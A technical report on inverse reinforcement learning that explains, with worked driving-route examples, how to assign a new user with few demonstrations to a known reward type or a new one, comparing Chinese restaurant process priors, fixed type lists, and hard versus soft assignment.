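# Assigning a new user to a known or a new reward type from few demonstrations

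## Demonstrators, reward types and the newcomer with little data

Some machine-learning systems learn what people want by observing what they do. These systems usually have a lot of data about people in general and very little about each new user. For example, a car's driver-assistance software might adapt to its owner. The manufacturer has logs from thousands of earlier drivers, and its software has sorted them into two groups: drivers who give up some comfort to arrive sooner, and drivers who prefer quiet roads and long gaps to the car ahead. A new owner has made three trips. The software can assign her to one of the two groups, treat her as a kind of driver that the logs do not contain, or wait to decide until she has driven more.

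A *demonstrator* is anyone whose behaviour such a system observes to learn what they want, and a *demonstration* is one observed piece of that behaviour, here a trip. The new owner is a *newcomer*, a demonstrator with few demonstrations who arrives after the system has learned its groups. Many demonstrators supply little data. Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *DriveDNA*, collected 975 hours of everyday human-controlled driving from 465 people. The median driver supplied 20 minutes of driving in motion, while ten drivers supplied 39% of the total.

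### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a *reward function*, a rule that scores states, actions or answers by how much somebody wants them, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car merging into a congested freeway. A *state* records the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of the merging car and its neighbour. An *action* is what the driver does in that state, such as braking or accelerating gently. The method uses recorded merges to estimate how drivers trade safety against speed, often as a set of weights on features that the designer chose in advance.

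People do not always take the action that serves them best, so the method needs a model of imperfect choice. The usual one is the Boltzmann model:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here R is the reward function, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The sum runs over every action a′ available in s. Each extra unit of Q multiplies an action's odds by e^β. Rawat and Rust recount in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that Ramachandran and Amir brought the formula into inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. Economists already used it under the name multinomial logit. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts it as the standard model of the demonstrator.

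β is the confidence parameter. When β is zero, the model predicts that people act at random, and as β grows, the predicted probability that they pick the best action approaches 1. Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed choices gives the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the demonstrations if the person had a given reward function.

How strongly a few trips favour one reward function over another depends on β, the assumed reliability of the driver's choices. Suppose, as an invented example, that the new driver chose the motorway over a back road on all three of her trips. The motorway is worth one unit more than the back road under the speed-minded group's reward function, and one unit less under the quiet-road group's. With β = 1, the three trips have a likelihood of 0.39 under the first reward function and 0.02 under the second, a ratio of about 20 to 1. With β = 3, the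 ratio exceeds 8,000 to 1. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) used β = 0.5 in its experiments, which would give a ratio of 4.5 to 1 here.

Even if the new driver drove more carefully, many reward functions would still fit her behaviour. Arora and Doshi point out that a function which scores everything zero fits any behaviour. Rawat and Rust explain that choices reveal only differences in Q. Two reward functions that agree on the observed trips can also predict different behaviour once the environment changes. The new driver may like the motorway for its speed or for its lack of junctions. We cannot tell which from her three trips, but we would need to know to predict her route when roadworks slow the motorway down.

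### The case for pooling people into types

The simplest way to use the manufacturer's logs is to fit one reward function to everyone, which can work well on average. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe to be the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. But average quality can improve while drivers with rare tastes still get poor routes. When tastes conflict, the average may describe no one. For example, if half the drivers want the motorway and half want to avoid it, the fitted function rates the two roads as equal.

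In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) measured this effect on randomly generated decision problems, with one 50-step demonstration per task. A model that assumed one common reward function slowly got worse as the number of tasks grew. Their model, which allowed reward functions to differ, got better because each additional task provided more information about how reward functions vary.

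At the other extreme, the system could fit a separate reward function to each person, using only that person's data. Three trips are too few for this. If a driver met no traffic jams on those trips, the system cannot learn how she weighs delay against a detour.

The compromise is to group demonstrators into *reward types*, each defined by a reward function that its members share. This function is estimated from all the members' data, so it can cover situations that an individual member never met. The newcomer's few demonstrations then only need to identify a type, rather than determine every weight in a reward function. *HAD-Gen* (2025) takes this approach in simulated traffic, grouping vehicle trajectories into driving styles and inferring one reward function for each style.

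Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the compromise in a highway simulator. A human subject drove in four assigned styles, which differed in whether the driver avoided other cars or rammed them, and in whether the driver minded leaving the road. The system then received another drive in one of those styles. Clustering the earlier drives and matching the new one to the clusters gave better results than learning from the new drive alone or lumping all the drives together. The test was easy, though, because one person acted out styles that differed much more than those of ordinary motorists, and the new drive was in a style already included in the earlier drives.

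### Choices between two AI answers

A person who reads two answers from a language model and picks one has also given a demonstration. Developers commonly train a reward function on such choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)):

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

This is the Boltzmann model with two actions and β = 1. The reward r replaces Q because nothing follows the choice. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) gives each "human type" its own r in this formula. It defines a human type as a group of people with the same reward model, which is what this report calls a reward type.

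The problem with a single shared reward function also carries over. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward function scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither user. If nine users in ten preferred the formal answer instead of one in two, the same fit would give that answer a 90% chance of being preferred, and a system that always chose the higher-scoring answer would give everyone the formal one.

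Data per person are also scarce here. Lee and colleagues note that users in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, average 5.7 conversations each. People can still differ greatly in what they want. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physical therapist and a patient who ask the same question about lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomical detail and treatment protocols, the patient wants plain instructions, and neither says so.

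### Prior, posterior and cold start

In a *mixture model*, the population consists of several types, each making up a certain share of it, and every person belongs to one type, which the system cannot see. A type's *prior* is the probability that the newcomer belongs to it before she has done anything, usually set to the type's share among earlier demonstrators. Its *posterior*, also called her *assignment probability* for that type, is the probability after her demonstrations. Bayes' rule gives the posteriors by multiplying each type's prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

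Suppose that 80% of the earlier drivers belonged to the quiet-road group. After three motorway trips, and with β = 1, the new driver has an 83% probability of belonging to the speed-minded group. With β = 0.5 the probability is only 53%, because the prior cancels nearly all of the evidence from the trips. In both cases the probabilities of the two groups add up to one, even if she resembles neither. The Chinese restaurant process reserves some prior probability for a type that the system has not yet seen, so the probabilities of the two known groups add up to less than one.

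A system faces a *cold start* when it must serve a person about whom it has almost no data. Bose and colleagues observe that the problem also arises for people with long histories, whenever a task depends on preferences that their earlier interactions did not involve. One of their two models of the problem is a mixture over user types, which the system updates by Bayes' rule after each answer to a question.

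Placing a person in a type also assumes that all of their demonstrations come from one reward function. If that holds, every further trip is evidence about the same function. But one person's goals can change between trips. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues introduced their problem with a driver who wants a safe trip to the store on one day and rushes to a meeting on another, and they sorted trips rather than people. If the new owner's three trips include one of each kind, the product of their likelihoods may favour a type that describes neither kind of trip.

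### Three models from 2011 and 2012

Three early papers set out the main options, all on small simulated problems. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf gave each demonstration its own reward function and linked these functions through a shared prior, which the system estimates from all the demonstrations. They also treated β as unknown. Their model forms no groups. A newcomer starts with a general expectation, learned from earlier demonstrators, about how reward functions vary, and her own data then narrow it.

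In the same year, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues sorted demonstrations into K clusters, where the designer sets K beforehand. Their algorithm alternates between computing the probability that each demonstration belongs to each cluster and using those probabilities as weights to refit each cluster's reward function and its share of the demonstrations. Once the clusters are fitted, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a new demonstration belongs to each one, assuming it comes from the same population as the old ones. Setting K too high did little harm in a small test with two kinds of demonstrator. With K = 5, the algorithm found two distinct ways of behaving, and the other three clusters were copies of these.

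In 2012, Choi and Kim's *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* used a Dirichlet process mixture, a mixture model whose number of clusters can grow with the data, and allowed a new demonstration to come from a reward function that no earlier demonstrator had. One of the paper's tests gave the system three demonstrations from each of three simulated drivers. One liked to drive fast in the left lane, another liked to drive fast in the right lane, and the third liked to drive slowly and hit other cars. The scores below measure how much value a driver would lose, under that driver's true reward function, if the system acted on the one it had learned.

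| Method | Loss on the original demonstrations | Loss on new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward function for each demonstration | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| At most three clusters | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| At most six clusters | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Open number of clusters | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The method that left the number of clusters open did best, but only modestly better than fitting each demonstration separately. The method with a fixed number did worst when the designer gave it the correct number, three, because its search settled on poor groupings. This is more a weakness of the search than of fixing the number. In a second test, on a grid of cells, both clustering methods did about as well as separate fitting when each demonstrator had given few demonstrations, and did better only as the data grew. The new demonstrations in the driving test all came from the same three drivers, so the table contains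 no score for a driver of an unknown type.

This work has led to three ways of treating a newcomer. The Chinese restaurant process rule gives each known type a prior probability in proportion to its size and reserves some probability for a new type. With a fixed set of types, the system must choose one it already has. The third approach describes the newcomer as a blend of several types or as a point on continuous scales, as many personalized reward models for language models do. The disagreement is about whether a few demonstrations can separate one type from another, whether a type's past frequency is evidence about the next person, and who bears the errors of the *majority default*, which treats a person as a member of the most common type because their own data are too few to show otherwise.

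## The Chinese restaurant process rule: leaving room for a new type

If M earlier demonstrators include nₖ members of type k, the Chinese restaurant process rule gives a newcomer these prior probabilities:

P(known type k) = nₖ / (α + M)

P(new type) = α / (α + M)

The concentration parameter α is a positive number that the designer chooses or the system estimates. It has the same effect as adding α imaginary people who belong to none of the known types.

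For example, a manufacturer might have logs from 99 drivers who regularly choose between a fast route and a scenic one. Eighty of them belong to type A and take the fast route with probability 0.9. The other 19 belong to type B and take it with probability 0.2. With α = 1, a new driver has an 80% prior probability of belonging to type A, 19% for type B and 1% for a new type.

The name comes from an image that *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (Gershman and Blei, 2011) credits to Pitman and Dubins. Customers enter a restaurant with infinitely many tables. Each customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already sitting there, or takes an empty table with probability proportional to α. Here the customers are demonstrators and the tables are reward types.

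### The case for an open number of types

A designer seldom knows in advance how many reward types a population contains. Gershman and Blei describe the common practice of fitting several models with different numbers of types and picking the one that best balances fit and simplicity. With the Chinese restaurant process, the designer fits a single model and infers the number of types along with the other unknowns. The number can also grow later, because any new demonstrator may start a new type. Neal (2000), in *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*, writes that a mixture with infinitely many components is often more realistic than one with only a few. That is plausible for driving, since the logs of a million drivers probably contain habits that the logs of 99 do not.

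Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated demonstrators on a 32-by-32 grid of coloured objects and varied the number of true reward functions from one to six. They compared methods that inferred this number with versions that fixed it at two or at five. The fixed versions imitated the demonstrators less well when their number was too low or too high. The performance of the methods that inferred the number depended less on the true number.

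The rule also keeps the advantage of pooling, since a newcomer who belongs to type A gets a reward function learned from 80 people. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) supports pooling when each person supplies little data. Its method grouped 30 users using 50 pieces of feedback from each, pooling the feedback within each group while the groups were still forming. It recovered the groups better than methods that first learned a separate model for each user. But the study compared ways of forming groups, so it does not show that the number of groups should stay open.

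The rule mainly helps with newcomers who fit none of the known types. If the system allows only types A and B, a third type has a prior of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it. Suppose a newcomer divides 20 trips equally between the two routes. The closed system then gives type B a probability of 98.7%, although members of type B take the fast route on about 4 trips in 20 and she took it on 10. More trips split the same way would raise that probability further. Under the Chinese restaurant process rule with α = 1, and with a base distribution that treats all habits as equally likely, the same 20 trips give a new type a probability of 55%.

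### Deriving the rule from a fixed number of types

The rule follows from an ordinary mixture model when the number of types grows without limit. Neal's derivation starts with K possible types whose shares of the population, p₁ to p_K, are unknown. The prior for these shares is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of numbers that add up to one, with density proportional to the product of the terms pₖ^(α/K − 1). This prior is the same for every type, and when α/K is small, it gives more probability to populations in which a few types contain nearly everyone.

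Now the system observes M demonstrators, with nₖ of them in type k. Bayes' rule multiplies the density by pₖ^nₖ for each type, so the exponents add up and the result is another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters nₖ + α/K. The probability that the next person belongs to type k is the average share of that type under the new distribution:

P(next person is of type k) = (nₖ + α/K) / (M + α)

In effect, every type starts with α/K of an imaginary member. With K = 2 and α = 1, the new user has an 80.5% chance of belonging to type A and a 19.5% chance of belonging to type B, which leaves no probability for a new type. With K = 10, the chances are 80.1% and 19.1%, and the eight empty types share the remaining 0.8%. With K = 100, the empty types share 0.98%.

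As K goes to infinity, α/K goes to zero, so the probability of a type that already has nₖ members approaches nₖ/(M + α). The probability of each empty type goes to zero, but the number of empty types grows as fast as that probability shrinks, so their total probability approaches α/(M + α). No user's behavior yet distinguishes one empty type from another, so the system can treat them all as a single possibility, "a new type".

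When a type gets its first member, the model draws the type's reward function from the *base distribution*, which describes what reward functions are plausible before any behaviour is known. Combining this draw with the Dirichlet limit gives a *Dirichlet process*. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, point out that draws from the resulting distribution repeat, even if the base distribution is smooth. These repeats make the process useful for grouping people, because without them any two drivers would have at least slightly different reward functions and there would be no types.

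Gershman and Blei also show that the order of arrival does not affect the probability of a grouping. Suppose two of three drivers share a type and the other has a type of her own. If she arrives last, the probability of this grouping is 1/(1 + α) × α/(2 + α). If she arrives second, it is α/(1 + α) × 1/(2 + α), which is the same. The system can therefore treat any demonstrator as the latest arrival. Neal's algorithms use this to sort the earlier demonstrators, removing each person from the grouping in turn and assigning that person again as a new arrival. Because order has no effect, the prior also ignores trends. Even if all 19 drivers of type B joined last month, the prior probability that the next driver is type B is still 19%.

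### What α controls

The i-th demonstrator opens a new type with probability α/(α + i − 1). The expected number of types among M people is the sum of these probabilities, which is about α ln(1 + M/α). For 99 drivers and α = 1, the approximation gives 4.6 and the exact sum is 5.2. Ten times as many drivers would add only about 2.3 types. Neal also interprets α in terms of pairs. Before the system has any data, two people share a type with probability 1/(1 + α), which is one half when α = 1.

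These formulas can guide the choice of α, but Gershman and Blei suggest giving α a prior and inferring its value from the logs. Neal notes that, for a given number of people, this inference depends only on the number of types. The 99 drivers fall into two types, and an α of about 0.2 best explains this. Using this value would reduce the newcomer's prior probability of belonging to a new type from 1% to 0.2%.

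In experiments, the best value of α has depended on the algorithm. Bighashdel and colleagues tested three true reward functions with 16 demonstrations of each, and got the best imitation with α between 0.5 and 1. Lower values produced fewer types and higher values produced more, and the error increased in both cases. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, used α = 3 and found similar results for values up to 10. With low values, their search tended to get stuck in a poor grouping early on. In their method, α affects both how well the search explores and how probable a new type is. A value that works well for sorting thousands of old trips may therefore give a poor estimate of the chance that the next driver is a new type.

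### Adding the newcomer's trips

Bayes' rule turns the rule's priors into assignment probabilities, and the denominator α + M cancels because it is the same for every type. If X stands for the newcomer's demonstrations, rₖ for the reward function of type k and G₀ for the base distribution, then:

P(type k | X) ∝ nₖ · P(X | rₖ)

P(new type | X) ∝ α · ∫ P(X | r) G₀(r) dr

A new type has no reward function yet, so the second line averages the likelihood of the newcomer's trips over every reward function the type might have, weighting each function by how plausible it was before the trips were observed. The integral computes this average, which is called the *marginal likelihood* of a new type.

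In the route example, a reward function amounts to a probability p of taking the fast route. Assume the base distribution is uniform, so every p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible for a new type. The newcomer makes four trips, two on each route. The likelihood of these trips is 0.9² × 0.1² under type A and 0.2² × 0.8² under type B. For a new type, it is the average of p²(1 − p)² over all p from 0 to 1, which is 1/30.

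| Type | Prior | Likelihood of the four trips | Prior × likelihood | Assignment probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.0081 | 0.00648 | 55.5% |
| B | 0.19 | 0.0256 | 0.00486 | 41.7% |
| New | 0.01 | 0.0333 | 0.00033 | 2.9% |

Type A has the highest posterior probability even though it fits the trips worst. The trips are about four times as likely under a new type as under type A, but type A's prior is 80 times as large. This default toward the majority type is only as reasonable as the assumption that a type's past frequency is evidence about the next person.

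The new type's flexibility also lowers its likelihood. The trips have their highest likelihood, 0.0625, when p is 0.5. The average over the base distribution is only about half of that, because the distribution also includes values such as 0.95, under which two scenic trips in four would be very unlikely. This reduction doesn't apply to the known types, because the system had settled their reward functions before the new user arrived. After 20 evenly split trips, the average falls to 27% of the highest likelihood, because a narrower range of p fits the data while the base distribution is as broad as before.

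The course text *Bayesian model selection* writes this penalty as a separate factor, equal to the standard error of the fitted value times √(2π), divided by the width of the range that the prior allows. For the 20 trips, this is 0.11 × 2.5 / 1, or about 0.28, which is close to the exact figure. The penalty grows quickly with the number of unknowns. If a reward function had ten weights and each contributed a factor of 0.27, the marginal likelihood of a new type would be about two millionths of its best likelihood.

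A designer who knows something about the missing types can reduce the penalty by building knowledge of which rewards are plausible into the base distribution. Choi and Kim list this among the advantages of their approach. If the designer had good reason to think that drivers of a new type take the fast route between 40% and 60% of the time, limiting the base distribution to that range would raise the new type's probability after 20 evenly split trips from 55% to 80%. But that distribution would be a poor fit for a new driver who takes the fast route 75% of the time.

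With the uniform base distribution and α = 1, a driver who keeps dividing her trips equally must make 20 trips before the probability that she belongs to a new type passes 50%. The table shows how this number depends on α and on the number of earlier drivers, with types A and B in a fixed 80-to-19 ratio.

| α | Earlier drivers | Expected number of types | Prior for a new type | Trips until a new type passes 50% |
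|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99 | 2.0 | 0.2% | 28 |
| 1 | 99 | 5.2 | 1% | 20 |
| 10 | 99 | 24 | 9.2% | 10 |
| 1 | 9,999 | 9.8 | 0.01% | 42 |

Increasing α fiftyfold lowers the threshold from 28 trips to 10, a large difference for someone who has made only four. The last row shows that a new type is harder to detect in a larger log if α stays the same, because the rule counts each additional driver of a known type as evidence that other types are rare.

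### Choi and Kim's transfer formula

The calculation so far assumes that the system knows exactly which types exist and what their reward functions are. In practice it infers both from the logs. Choi and Kim worked out how to carry that uncertainty over to a new demonstration without running the whole analysis again. For one particular grouping of the logs, their prior for the new reward function r is:

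P(r | grouping) = α/(α + M) · G₀(r) + 1/(α + M) · Σₖ nₖ δ(r − rₖ)

The symbol δ(r − rₖ) denotes a *point mass*, which puts all of a type's probability on the one reward function learned for it. The prior is therefore a few spikes, each with a height proportional to the size of its type, on top of a low, smooth background. For the background, Choi and Kim used a normal distribution for each weight in the reward function.

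In this formula, M and nₖ count trajectories instead of people. When a few people supply much of the data, as in the DriveDNA collection, their tastes will therefore look much more common than they are.

Choi and Kim's algorithm draws N samples from the posterior distribution, and each sample is a complete grouping with its own number of types and its own reward functions. The system averages the prior over all the samples, so if some split type A into two subtypes and others keep it whole, both versions contribute in proportion to how often they occur. It then multiplies this average by the likelihood of the newcomer's demonstration.

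The result is a distribution over reward functions, but a system that has to act may need a single one. Choi and Kim use the mean. To compute it quickly, they replace the smooth background with one more spike, at the reward function r̂ that maximises P(X | r) × G₀(r). This is the best estimate from the newcomer's demonstration and the base distribution alone, without the logs. The mean is then a weighted average:

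E[r | X] ≈ (1/Z) · [ α · P(X | r̂) · r̂ + (1/N) · Σ nₖ · P(X | rₖ) · rₖ ]

The sum runs over all the types in all N samples, and Z makes the weights add up to one. A new user who behaves like a large known type gets a reward function close to that type's. If no known type can explain her behaviour, the first term dominates and she gets the function estimated from her own data.

### Three ways to score a new type

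The spike at r̂ is a shortcut for the integral in the marginal likelihood. In the route example the integral has an exact solution, but in most inverse reinforcement learning problems it does not. The likelihood depends on Q-values, so the system has to solve a planning problem for every reward function it tries. Researchers have therefore used substitutes that take less computation, which can change the answer considerably.

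One substitute is to draw a single reward function from the base distribution and use its likelihood. Rajasekaran and colleagues do this in each round of their algorithm. The estimate is unbiased because the likelihood averages to the integral over many draws, but a single draw is very noisy. After 20 evenly split trips, a draw of p = 0.5 gives the new type a probability of 82%, and a draw of p = 0.9 gives it 0.02%. The exact probability is 55%, but only 37% of draws would put the new type above 50%.

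Neal explains that the problem gets worse with more complicated data, because the reward functions that fit a given person usually occupy a small part of the base distribution, and a handful of draws may miss it. The probability of a new type then comes out much too low. His remedy, when sorting a whole set of demonstrators, is to divide α among several random draws. If a demonstrator is currently alone in a type, the algorithm keeps that type's reward function as one of the candidates. With enough repetitions, this gives the correct distribution even if each step uses only one or two candidates. A system that scores a newcomer just once can't rely on repetition, so it needs many draws.

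Choi and Kim's shortcut errs in the opposite direction. With a uniform base distribution, r̂ is the reward function that fits the newcomer best, and an average cannot exceed the best value. So the shortcut removes the penalty for flexibility and overstates how probable a new type is. A normal base distribution pulls r̂ towards its centre, but the system still chooses r̂ after seeing the newcomer's trips. The table gives the new type's probability in the route example, with α = 1.

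| Way of scoring the new type | After 4 evenly split trips | After 20 | Trips until it passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | 2.9% | 55% | 20 |
| One random draw | anywhere from 0 to 5.2% | anywhere from 0 to 82% | depends on the draw |
| Best fit to the newcomer | 5.2% | 82% | 14 |

The example has only one unknown number. With many unknown weights, the penalty for flexibility can be very large, so leaving it out matters more. Choi and Kim used the shortcut to compute an average reward function, where some extra emphasis on the newcomer's own data may do little harm. The shortcut is riskier as a test of whether she belongs to a new type.

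### Hard and soft assignment

The system can use the assignment probabilities in two ways. Hard assignment uses only the most probable type's prediction, while soft assignment averages the predictions of all types, weighted by their probabilities. After the newcomer's four trips, hard assignment places her in type A and predicts the fast route with probability 0.9. Soft assignment predicts it with probability 0.555 × 0.9 + 0.417 × 0.2 + 0.029 × 0.5, or about 0.60.

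Both methods would suggest the fast route for the fifth trip, but hard assignment greatly understates the chance that the suggestion is wrong. Hard assignment is also unstable, as the next table shows for a driver who keeps using each route half the time.

| Trips so far | Type A | Type B | New type | Hard prediction of the fast route | Soft prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
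| 4 | 55.5% | 41.7% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 40.7% | 54.3% | 5.0% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 9.6% | 71.7% | 18.7% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.6% | 44.5% | 54.9% | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Between the fourth trip and the sixth, the hard prediction falls from 0.90 to 0.20, although the driver has not changed her habits. The soft prediction falls only from 0.60 to 0.50. But soft assignment is not always closer to the truth. After 12 trips it predicts 0.32, because type B has nearly displaced type A and the new type is still improbable. After 20 trips, only hard assignment is exactly right.

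*Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) describes a recommendation system that uses soft assignment before a new user has responded. The system groups users from earlier cohorts and begins with a belief averaged over the groups the new user might belong to. It then replaces this average with a single Beta distribution, a simple curve over probabilities, with the same mean. In the route example, that mean would be 0.76. This is the right prediction for the first trip, but a single curve centred near 0.76 would imply that many drivers take the fast route about three times in four, when none of the 99 do.

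Another problem with averaging reward functions, as Choi and Kim's formula does, is that the result can favor a route that neither type ranks first. Suppose there is a third route, a ring road. Type A scores the fast route 10, the ring road 7 and the scenic route 0, while type B scores them 0, 7 and 10. If the newcomer is equally likely to belong to either type, the average scores are 5, 7 and 5, so the ring road ranks first.

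Averaging the two types' reward functions leads to a sensible recommendation, because the ring road is worth 7 to the driver whichever type she belongs to, while each of the other routes is worth either 10 or nothing. But the averaged reward function does not describe her behavior correctly. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, it predicts that she will take the ring road on 79% of her trips, whereas drivers of either type take it on about 5%. A system that must forecast what she will do should average the types' predictions rather than their reward functions.

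Rajasekaran and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fitted one reward function to 25 aggressive and 25 evasive drives in a simple simulator. The aggressive driver cut in front of other cars after overtaking them, and the evasive driver stayed as far from other cars as possible. The single reward function produced a path that was "neither evasive nor aggressive". It gave the demonstrations a likelihood of about 10⁻¹¹, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻³ when the method found two clusters and fitted a reward function to each.

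### Neural networks and the cost of the method

Choi and Kim, like Rajasekaran and colleagues, used reward functions that are weighted sums of features chosen by the designer. Bighashdel and colleagues used a neural network instead. All types share a base network with five hidden layers, which turns a description of the state into reward features. Each type has its own small output layer, or *head*, that converts these features into a reward, so opening a new type means adding a head.

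To assign a demonstration, the algorithm removes it from its current type, creates a new head with fresh starting values, and works out how someone with the new head's reward function would behave. It multiplies the likelihood under each existing head by the number of demonstrations assigned to that head, and the likelihood under the new head by α. It then picks a type at random with probability proportional to these products, deletes any type that has no members left, and adjusts the network to fit the demonstration better. A variant proposes a type from the Chinese restaurant process prior and accepts or rejects it by comparing likelihoods. Each round takes less time, but it needs more rounds and is slower overall.

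This design extends pooling to people of a new type. Under the basic rule, the first member of a new type gets only the base distribution from earlier demonstrators. Here she also gets the shared features, so the system only has to learn how she weighs them. But like a single random draw, the fresh head will usually explain the newcomer poorly even if her tastes are new, because it is untrained and the system has already fitted the competing heads to other people. During training, the algorithm has many chances to open a new type because it passes over the demonstrations repeatedly, but it has only one chance for a newcomer whom the system scores once.

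A new type can also come from inconsistent behaviour rather than a new taste. In a more realistic driving simulator, Rajasekaran and colleagues generated 25 aggressive and 25 evasive drives and expected two clusters. Their method found five, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 drives. The three small clusters held drives that were inconsistent with the rest because of how the researchers had generated them. The researchers count it as an advantage that keeping these drives apart protected the two main reward functions. For a newcomer, however, a new type is ambiguous, because the person may have a new taste or may only have made a few erratic trips.

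The likelihood model also affects the assignment. Arora and colleagues object to the Boltzmann formula because it computes the probability of each action separately, so the probability of a whole demonstration depends partly on how many choices the person faced. Their method instead assigns probabilities to whole trajectories according to total reward, and it replaces the α-based prior with a term in the objective that favours few clusters. In a simulation of a robot that sorted onions in two ways, it recovered the reward functions more accurately than Choi and Kim's method. It found two clusters in most runs and only one in a few.

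Computation remains the main practical obstacle. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) write in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Bayesian methods with an open number of types need much more computation than methods with a fixed number, and that few researchers have applied them where states and actions vary continuously, as they do in real driving. Their own method leaves the number of types open without using the Chinese restaurant process. It learns a compact representation of each trajectory, groups trajectories with similar representations, and then fits a reward function to each group. It can take in unseen behaviour without full retraining, and it grouped trajectories and learned rewards better than Ess-InfoGAIL, a neural-network method that needs the number of types in advance. Because it groups by similarity of behaviour, it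 does not combine the evidence from a newcomer's trips with a prior probability that her type is new.

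## Choosing among a fixed set of known types

A system with a fixed set of types learns K reward functions from its logs, one for each type. For a new user, it divides all the probability among those types, as the Chinese restaurant process rule would without its term for a new type. The designer may choose K directly or use a statistical criterion to set it, but the system adds no types after learning ends.

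### The case for a short list

Supporters of this approach claim that people who do the same task differ in many details but follow only a few broad strategies. Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021), in *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, put the usual number at three to five. They asked 20 people to assemble an IKEA bookcase in any order they liked, and 18 finished. The task has 32 connections, which people can make in more than 10²³ orders. Yet 14 of the 18 joined all the long and short boards in one go, and clustering people by the order of their stages produced three main groups.

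A short list of types takes little data to learn. If a task has four common strategies and the system needs five people to learn each one, about 20 demonstrators are enough. Classifying a newcomer is also quick. The system can work out in advance how each type behaves, so it only has to compute the likelihood of the newcomer's demonstrations under each of the K types and compare the results. Scoring a new type takes a lot of computation because it requires averaging over all possible reward functions, and the system avoids that step here.

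Nemlekar and colleagues tried this on newcomers to an online assembly game. They learned the types from 20 players, then tested a program that inferred a new player's type and carried out the next supporting step. The 52 players who completed this test finished about 17% faster with the program's help than without it. Because the comparison was with no help, the result supports quick classification but doesn't show that a closed list of types works better than an open one.

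### A robot that infers a worker's type

In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) built an early system that covered every step from raw demonstrations to a robot's actions. In their main task, a person placed screws in three positions and a robot drilled them. Eighteen people first swapped roles with the robot and each showed it three times how they wanted it to drill, which gave 54 sequences of alternating human and robot actions.

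The system describes each type by a *transition matrix*, a table of the probabilities that one action follows another. It starts with k random matrices and assigns each sequence to the matrix under which that sequence is most probable. It then recalculates each matrix from the sequences assigned to it and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

More types always allow a closer fit, so the system chooses k by the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts a penalty for complexity:

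BIC = log-likelihood − ½ · k · |A| · (|A| − 1) · ln n

Here |A| is the number of possible actions and n is the number of sequences. With seven actions, each extra type would add 42 unknown probabilities. With 54 sequences, an extra type would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 84 to be worth adding. The researchers tried every k from 2 to 10, so they could not have found that everyone belonged to one type.

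Nikolaidis and colleagues considered a Dirichlet process prior, but used a uniform prior because it was sufficient for their task. Under a uniform prior, the size of a type doesn't affect the probability that a newcomer belongs to it. This matters when the newcomer has supplied little data. In the route example, after two trips on each route, a closed list gives type A a probability of 57% if the prior uses the population shares, but gives type B 76% if the prior is uniform.

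The system next uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function for each type. It then plans with a *mixed-observability Markov decision process*, a model in which the robot can see the state of the workbench but not the person's type. The robot starts with a probability for each type, based on the newcomer's demonstrations, and can update these probabilities as the person acts. Its plan specifies an action for each combination of workbench state and type probabilities, and accounts for what the robot may learn later.

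The researchers left out one person at a time, clustered the other 17, and found the same two types every time. "Safe" workers wanted all the screws in place before drilling began, and "efficient" workers wanted the robot to drill each screw as soon as they had placed it. The system's classifications agreed with a human expert's labels 96.5% of the time, which the researchers attribute to the clear separation between the two types.

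A plan learned only from the newcomer's own three sequences did about as well as the robot's type-based plan when the person placed the screws in the demonstrated order. When a simulated person began to place screws at random, only the individual plan got worse. This supports pooling, but the order of placement had no bearing on a person's type, so the test did not include anyone with new preferences.

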